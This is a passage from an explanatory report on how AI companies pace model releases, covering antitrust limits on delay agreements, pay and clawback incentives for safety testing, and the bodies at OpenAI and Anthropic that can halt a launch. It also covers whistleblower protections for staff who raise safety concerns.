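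Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with stricter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, limits on China's remote use of data centres, and better protection against theft. These measures could preserve the American lead while American companies wait, but they would make it harder to persuade China to join. China's "Cold War playbook" response shows that there is already little trust.

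The objection is weaker against a minimum testing time before release, because research can continue during the tests. Governments unwilling to slow research could still require longer tests.

### Could companies simply agree to wait?

US antitrust law makes it risky for rivals to agree to wait for each other. It restricts agreements between competitors that limit competition, and an agreement to delay new products could count as one. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. It is unclear whether enforcers would allow companies to coordinate their pace, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

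An agreement between AI companies on launch dates might break antitrust law even if its purpose was safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable. AI companies would be making a similar argument if they defended their agreement by saying that racing was unsafe.

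Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and argue that there are other ways to organise safety talks. Their suspicion is reasonable, because a broad exemption could let companies discuss prices or keep out newcomers in the name of safety. Companies can probably do much of the useful safety work without an exemption. Sharing test methods and accident reports is much less likely to break the law than agreeing when to launch, especially if companies publish the results and let smaller developers take part.

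Legislation is a safer way to delay releases than a private agreement. If a law required four weeks of testing, each company would be obeying the government, not making a deal with its competitors. The law would also bind any company that had refused to join such a deal, which is the company whose early release the others fear most.

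## What can a company change in its own pay and decision rules?

A company that pays a bonus for launching by June can drop the bonus or give the release decision to people who would not receive it. A law that makes every company wait would not remove the bonus.

### How much pay has to be at stake?

Suppose a manager decides when testing stops, and she loses $10,000 of her bonus for each week the launch is delayed. The company will also take back some of her past pay if it finds a serious fault within a few years. As in the worked example, an untested model has a 20% chance of a serious fault and k is 0.25.

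| Pay she could lose | Chance that the company finds the fault in time | Weeks of testing she would want | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 100% | 0 | 20% |
| $1m | 100% | 6.4 | 4% |
| $1m | 50% | 3.7 | 8% |
| $1m | 25% | 0.9 | 16% |

Halving the manager's weekly penalty for lateness has the same effect as doubling the pay she could lose. With a weekly penalty of $5,000, the manager in the third row would test for 6.4 weeks instead of 3.7. Cutting the penalty is usually the better change, because it doesn't require the company to find the fault later.

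If the company removed the penalty altogether but left $1m at stake, she would have no reason ever to stop testing. Someone with a fixed salary and a duty to weigh the danger against the cost of delay is a safer choice.

Taking pay back can also lead people to hide faults. If the manager discovers a serious fault a month after the launch, reporting it costs her $1m. If she has an even chance of keeping it secret, staying silent saves her $500,000 on average.

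American aviation reduces this problem by being lenient with people who report their mistakes. Since 1976 pilots have sent reports to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. An AI company could similarly let staff keep their pay if they report a fault promptly, and reclaim it only from people who concealed a fault or ignored a warning.

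### What happened when other industries changed their pay?

At the American bank Wells Fargo, sales targets led staff to open millions of accounts without customers' permission. The bank took back about $69m from its former chief executive, John Stumpf, but only once the scandal had become national news in 2016, almost three years after the Los Angeles Times described the pressure on staff. The possibility of losing pay evidently didn't prevent the harm.

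British regulators tried to make the threat more credible after the 2008 financial crisis. They required banks to hold back part of senior managers' bonuses for up to seven years. In 2025 they shortened the wait to four years, partly to help British banks compete. An AI company that held back pay on its own could also struggle to compete, because a rival could offer its researchers pay without the wait.

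Rules for reclaiming pay may also push staff toward harmful behaviour that the rules don't cover. Lilian Chan and colleagues found in 2015 that American firms with such rules relied less on accounting tricks and more on real cuts, such as lower research spending, to make short-term profits look better. If an AI company reclaimed pay only for failures that its standard tests should have caught, staff might neglect the dangers those tests leave out.

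A different weakness of safety bonuses is that they depend on what the company counts. The drilling company Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, where an explosion killed 11 people in April 2010. The company's executives still received safety bonuses for that year because its overall incident rate was low. They gave the money away after a public outcry.

Paying bonuses for low incident counts would be an especially bad idea at an AI company, because the staff who searched for incidents most thoroughly would lose their bonus. A better scheme might reward staff for finding serious faults before release. Outsiders would have to judge which faults are serious, because staff could otherwise earn more by exaggerating trivial ones.

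After a panel blew out of a 737 in January 2024, Boeing made safety and quality 60% of the annual bonus in its commercial aircraft division. Financial results had previously counted for 75%. It is hard to know how much this change helped, because the US regulator was also limiting Boeing's production and watching its factories more closely.

### What do Anthropic's pay rules reward?

Anthropic's pay rules give some of its overseers little reason to rush releases. The chair of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints most of the company's directors, gets a fixed annual fee, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. From 2027, directors who don't work for the company will receive $100,000 in cash and $325,000 in shares each year.

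About three quarters of the directors' standard pay is in shares, but the amounts are small. Under the earlier estimate that a 90-day delay to all future profits costs shareholders 2.4% of the value of their shares, a director would lose about $7,800 on one year's award, while an employee with average holdings would lose about $1m. Unless directors own many other shares, they have much less to lose from a delay than the staff do.

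Financial Express reports that Dario Amodei's 2025 share award vests every quarter, but only if the stock market listing took effect. The 1.7 million shares were worth about $143m at the listing price. The award depended on completing the listing, not on launching a model, though he would have lost it if a safety problem had stopped the listing. He already owned shares worth more than $20bn, so the award probably made little difference to him.

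Now that Anthropic trades on Nasdaq, it must have a policy for reclaiming executives' bonuses if it has to correct its accounts. That requirement covers only pay based on financial results, including the share price. It doesn't cover shares that vest with time, and releasing a dangerous model doesn't trigger it. Anthropic could adopt a second policy for reclaiming pay after safety failures without waiting for a regulator.

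Anthropic has already restricted when staff can sell their shares. After two early opportunities, most employees have to schedule their sales in advance, and many must wait 60 days between making the plan and selling, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. An employee who learns of a hidden fault therefore can't quickly sell before the public finds out. But an employee scheduled to sell in March may not want a February launch delayed.

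Making shares vest later would keep staff exposed to the consequences of a bad release for longer, but it would also make objecting more expensive. If all of an employee's shares vest after four years, she loses them all by resigning in protest after three. If they vest in equal monthly amounts over the same period, she loses only a quarter.

A company can avoid this by letting shares vest as usual and restricting their sale for several years. An employee who leaves keeps her shares but still loses money if a fault emerges. The restriction should cover only part of the shares, because people with some savings find it easier to refuse an order.

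### Could the launch date wait for the tests?

A company could wait to set a launch date until the system has passed its tests. It might schedule the launch for three weeks after the final review, and book the marketing and the party only once that review is done. OpenAI, by contrast, invited staff to the GPT-4o launch party before testing began.

This could also make staff more honest. In Austin's model of software deadlines, a developer hides a shortcut because asking for more time damages her reputation. Basten and colleagues give that damage a value of 4. If it fell below 2, a developer who expected her colleague to be honest would always ask for more time, and if it fell below 1, she would ask even if she expected her colleague to hide problems.

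Without a release date, however, the work may take longer than it needs to, and customers and data centre operators need some notice. A company could give them a range of dates and promise to supply an older model if the new one isn't ready. With no fixed date to enforce, managers could instead put pressure on whoever decides whether the tests have passed, so that person should have no stake in the launch.

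### Who can stop a release at OpenAI?

The rules OpenAI described in November 2026 partly prioritize safety evidence over the release date. At each safety review, the company asks whether the model and its safeguards together are good enough for the next stage. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases. It says its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so the group might not see all of them. The chief executive still makes the final decision on releases under the company's safety framework.

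OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of its researchers' concerns, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). This is good evidence that staff can influence a release, but weaker evidence that they have the authority to block one on their own, because management agreed with them.

Management also controls the reviewers' jobs. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Reviewers would be harder to pressure if management needed the board's consent to reorganise or dismiss them.

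*Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee has this power under an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general. The foundation can also appoint and remove every director of the commercial company.

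Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, can observe the company's board but not vote on it.

Even a director with no shares has the foundation's money to consider. The foundation's 26% stake would be worth about $325bn at the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI sought in November. If a delay reduced the value of shareholders' stakes by 2.4%, the foundation would lose almost $8bn that it could otherwise spend on charity.

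There is no publicly known case of the committee overruling Altman on a release. In November 2025, Kolter declined to say whether it had ever halted one, because its proceedings are confidential. The committee could publish the number of releases it has delayed without revealing technical secrets, which would help outsiders judge whether it uses its power.

### Who can stop a release at Anthropic?

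Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to balance profit against the public interest. The trust can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the five trustees should have no financial interest in the company, and they elect their own successors. The company's board chose the first trustees.

The trust can't block a launch directly. It also can't dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. If the trustees objected to a release and the directors they had appointed ignored them, the trustees would have to replace those directors, and the new directors would then have to overrule the chief executive. That could take longer than the days or weeks left before a launch, although threatening to replace the directors might be enough.

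A decision about a dangerous release might not reach the board. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen an explicit requirement to refer such decisions to it.

Anthropic expected the trust to ensure that leaders have incentives to evaluate models carefully and not to put being first to market above everything else, though it didn't expect the trust to intervene in everyday decisions. The board could create these incentives through pay. Vas Narasimhan chairs its compensation committee and also sits on its safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. He is therefore well placed to propose that executives lose pay after a serious safety failure.

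The trust has used its power to appoint directors, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025 (Advanced Television, *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board*, 2025). It has not publicly removed a director or forced the company to delay a model.

Anthropic's seven founders can also get around the trust. They hold 50.1% of the general vote, so they can choose the other three directors. They can also dissolve the trust if all seven agree and a majority of voting shareholders approves, according to NPR. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School warned that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model for more tests.

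Requiring all seven founders to agree gives the trust some protection, because one dissenter can save it. But one of the seven is Dario Amodei, the chief executive the trust is supposed to check. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, and considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

| Who | Power over a release | Has it publicly said no? |
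|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Recommends | No known public veto, since it has none |
| OpenAI's chief executive | Decides | The company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can halt a release | No known case |
| Anthropic's trust | Indirect, through four of seven directors | No known case |
| Anthropic's founders | Indirect, through three directors and most general votes | No known case as a voting group |

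### Can overseers say no and keep their power?

Overseers can lose their power by using it. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) describes a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School that compares OpenAI and Anthropic with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's could overrule its owner, Unilever, to protect the brand's social mission.

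In 2021 those directors decided to end sales by the company's Israeli licensee. Unilever's market value fell by more than $20bn over the following months, though other things may have contributed. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream, against the directors' wishes. It later spun off its ice cream business.

Fried sees the same pattern in the OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman in 2023. The directors most concerned with safety lost their seats as a result. He thinks overseers need limits so that they don't push investors too far. In June he told Gioino that a large majority of Anthropic's investors could end its trust, which he considered a useful constraint. Under the terms that NPR reported after the listing, outside investors can't end the trust without the founders, which means that much of the constraint now comes from the people the trust oversees.

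Both failures are weak evidence of how well a power to delay a model would work. The Ben & Jerry's dispute was about politics, and an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not AI safety, had led OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman. Both boards also made drastic decisions. A three-week delay to one model costs investors far less than losing the chief executive, so they have less reason to fight it. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, its staff did not revolt.

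A company has reason to give its overseers a narrow power that they will use often. A committee that must approve every major release can make delay routine by sometimes asking for another two weeks. If it has always approved releases, its first refusal will look like a crisis.

### Where can staff take an objection?

Overseers depend on employees to tell them about problems. At OpenAI, the executives who received the warnings about weak monitoring in 2026 also wanted the tests finished quickly. According to Tom's Hardware, David Robinson, who left the company in the autumn, said he should have stayed and fought for change, but the pace of work made that nearly impossible.

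Employees take a risk when they share information outside the company. According to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules and shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Representative Greg Casar suggested that they were whistleblowers. OpenAI didn't disclose what they had shared, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Other employees may still have concluded that it is safer to keep quiet.

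Since January 2026, California's law on frontier AI has protected whistleblowing by employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or someone inside the company with the power to act. They need reasonable grounds to believe that the company has broken the law or is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. A catastrophe broadly means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1bn in damage.

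Under those conditions, an engineer outside the safety teams may not qualify for protection, and a rushed test may not look catastrophic in advance. The law doesn't list private safety organisations among the places to report, so it might not have helped the three researchers. An older California law protects employees more broadly, but mainly when they report something they reasonably believe is illegal, and skipping a useful test often isn't illegal.

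The frontier AI law also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. They must send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern and inform officers and directors every quarter. If OpenAI's employees had used such a channel in the spring, the directors might have learned of the weak monitoring before July. A quarterly report would be too slow for a model due to launch next week, so companies should send urgent objections to the board's safety committee the same day.

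Anthropic's listing gave its staff another protection, under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. This federal law protects employees of listed companies who report that shareholders are being misled, which could include false statements about safety. But enforcement can take years. In 2017 the US Labor Department ordered Wells Fargo to rehire a manager the bank had dismissed in 2010 after he reported suspected fraud. In the EU, whistleblower protection has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

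Outside assessors give staff another way to raise concerns. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can remove confidential details but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

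Exit agreements matter because some people speak up only after leaving. California's frontier AI law forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, and federal rules forbid agreements that stop people from reporting to the US securities regulator. Neither clearly protects someone who talks to a journalist about a rushed test, as Kokotajlo talked to Vox about OpenAI's exit terms. In 2024 Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly.

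Companies could promise never to take away anyone's vested shares for lawful criticism. At a private company such as OpenAI, the promise should also cover the right to join share sales, because a former employee who can't sell her shares may be as afraid to speak as one who could lose them.
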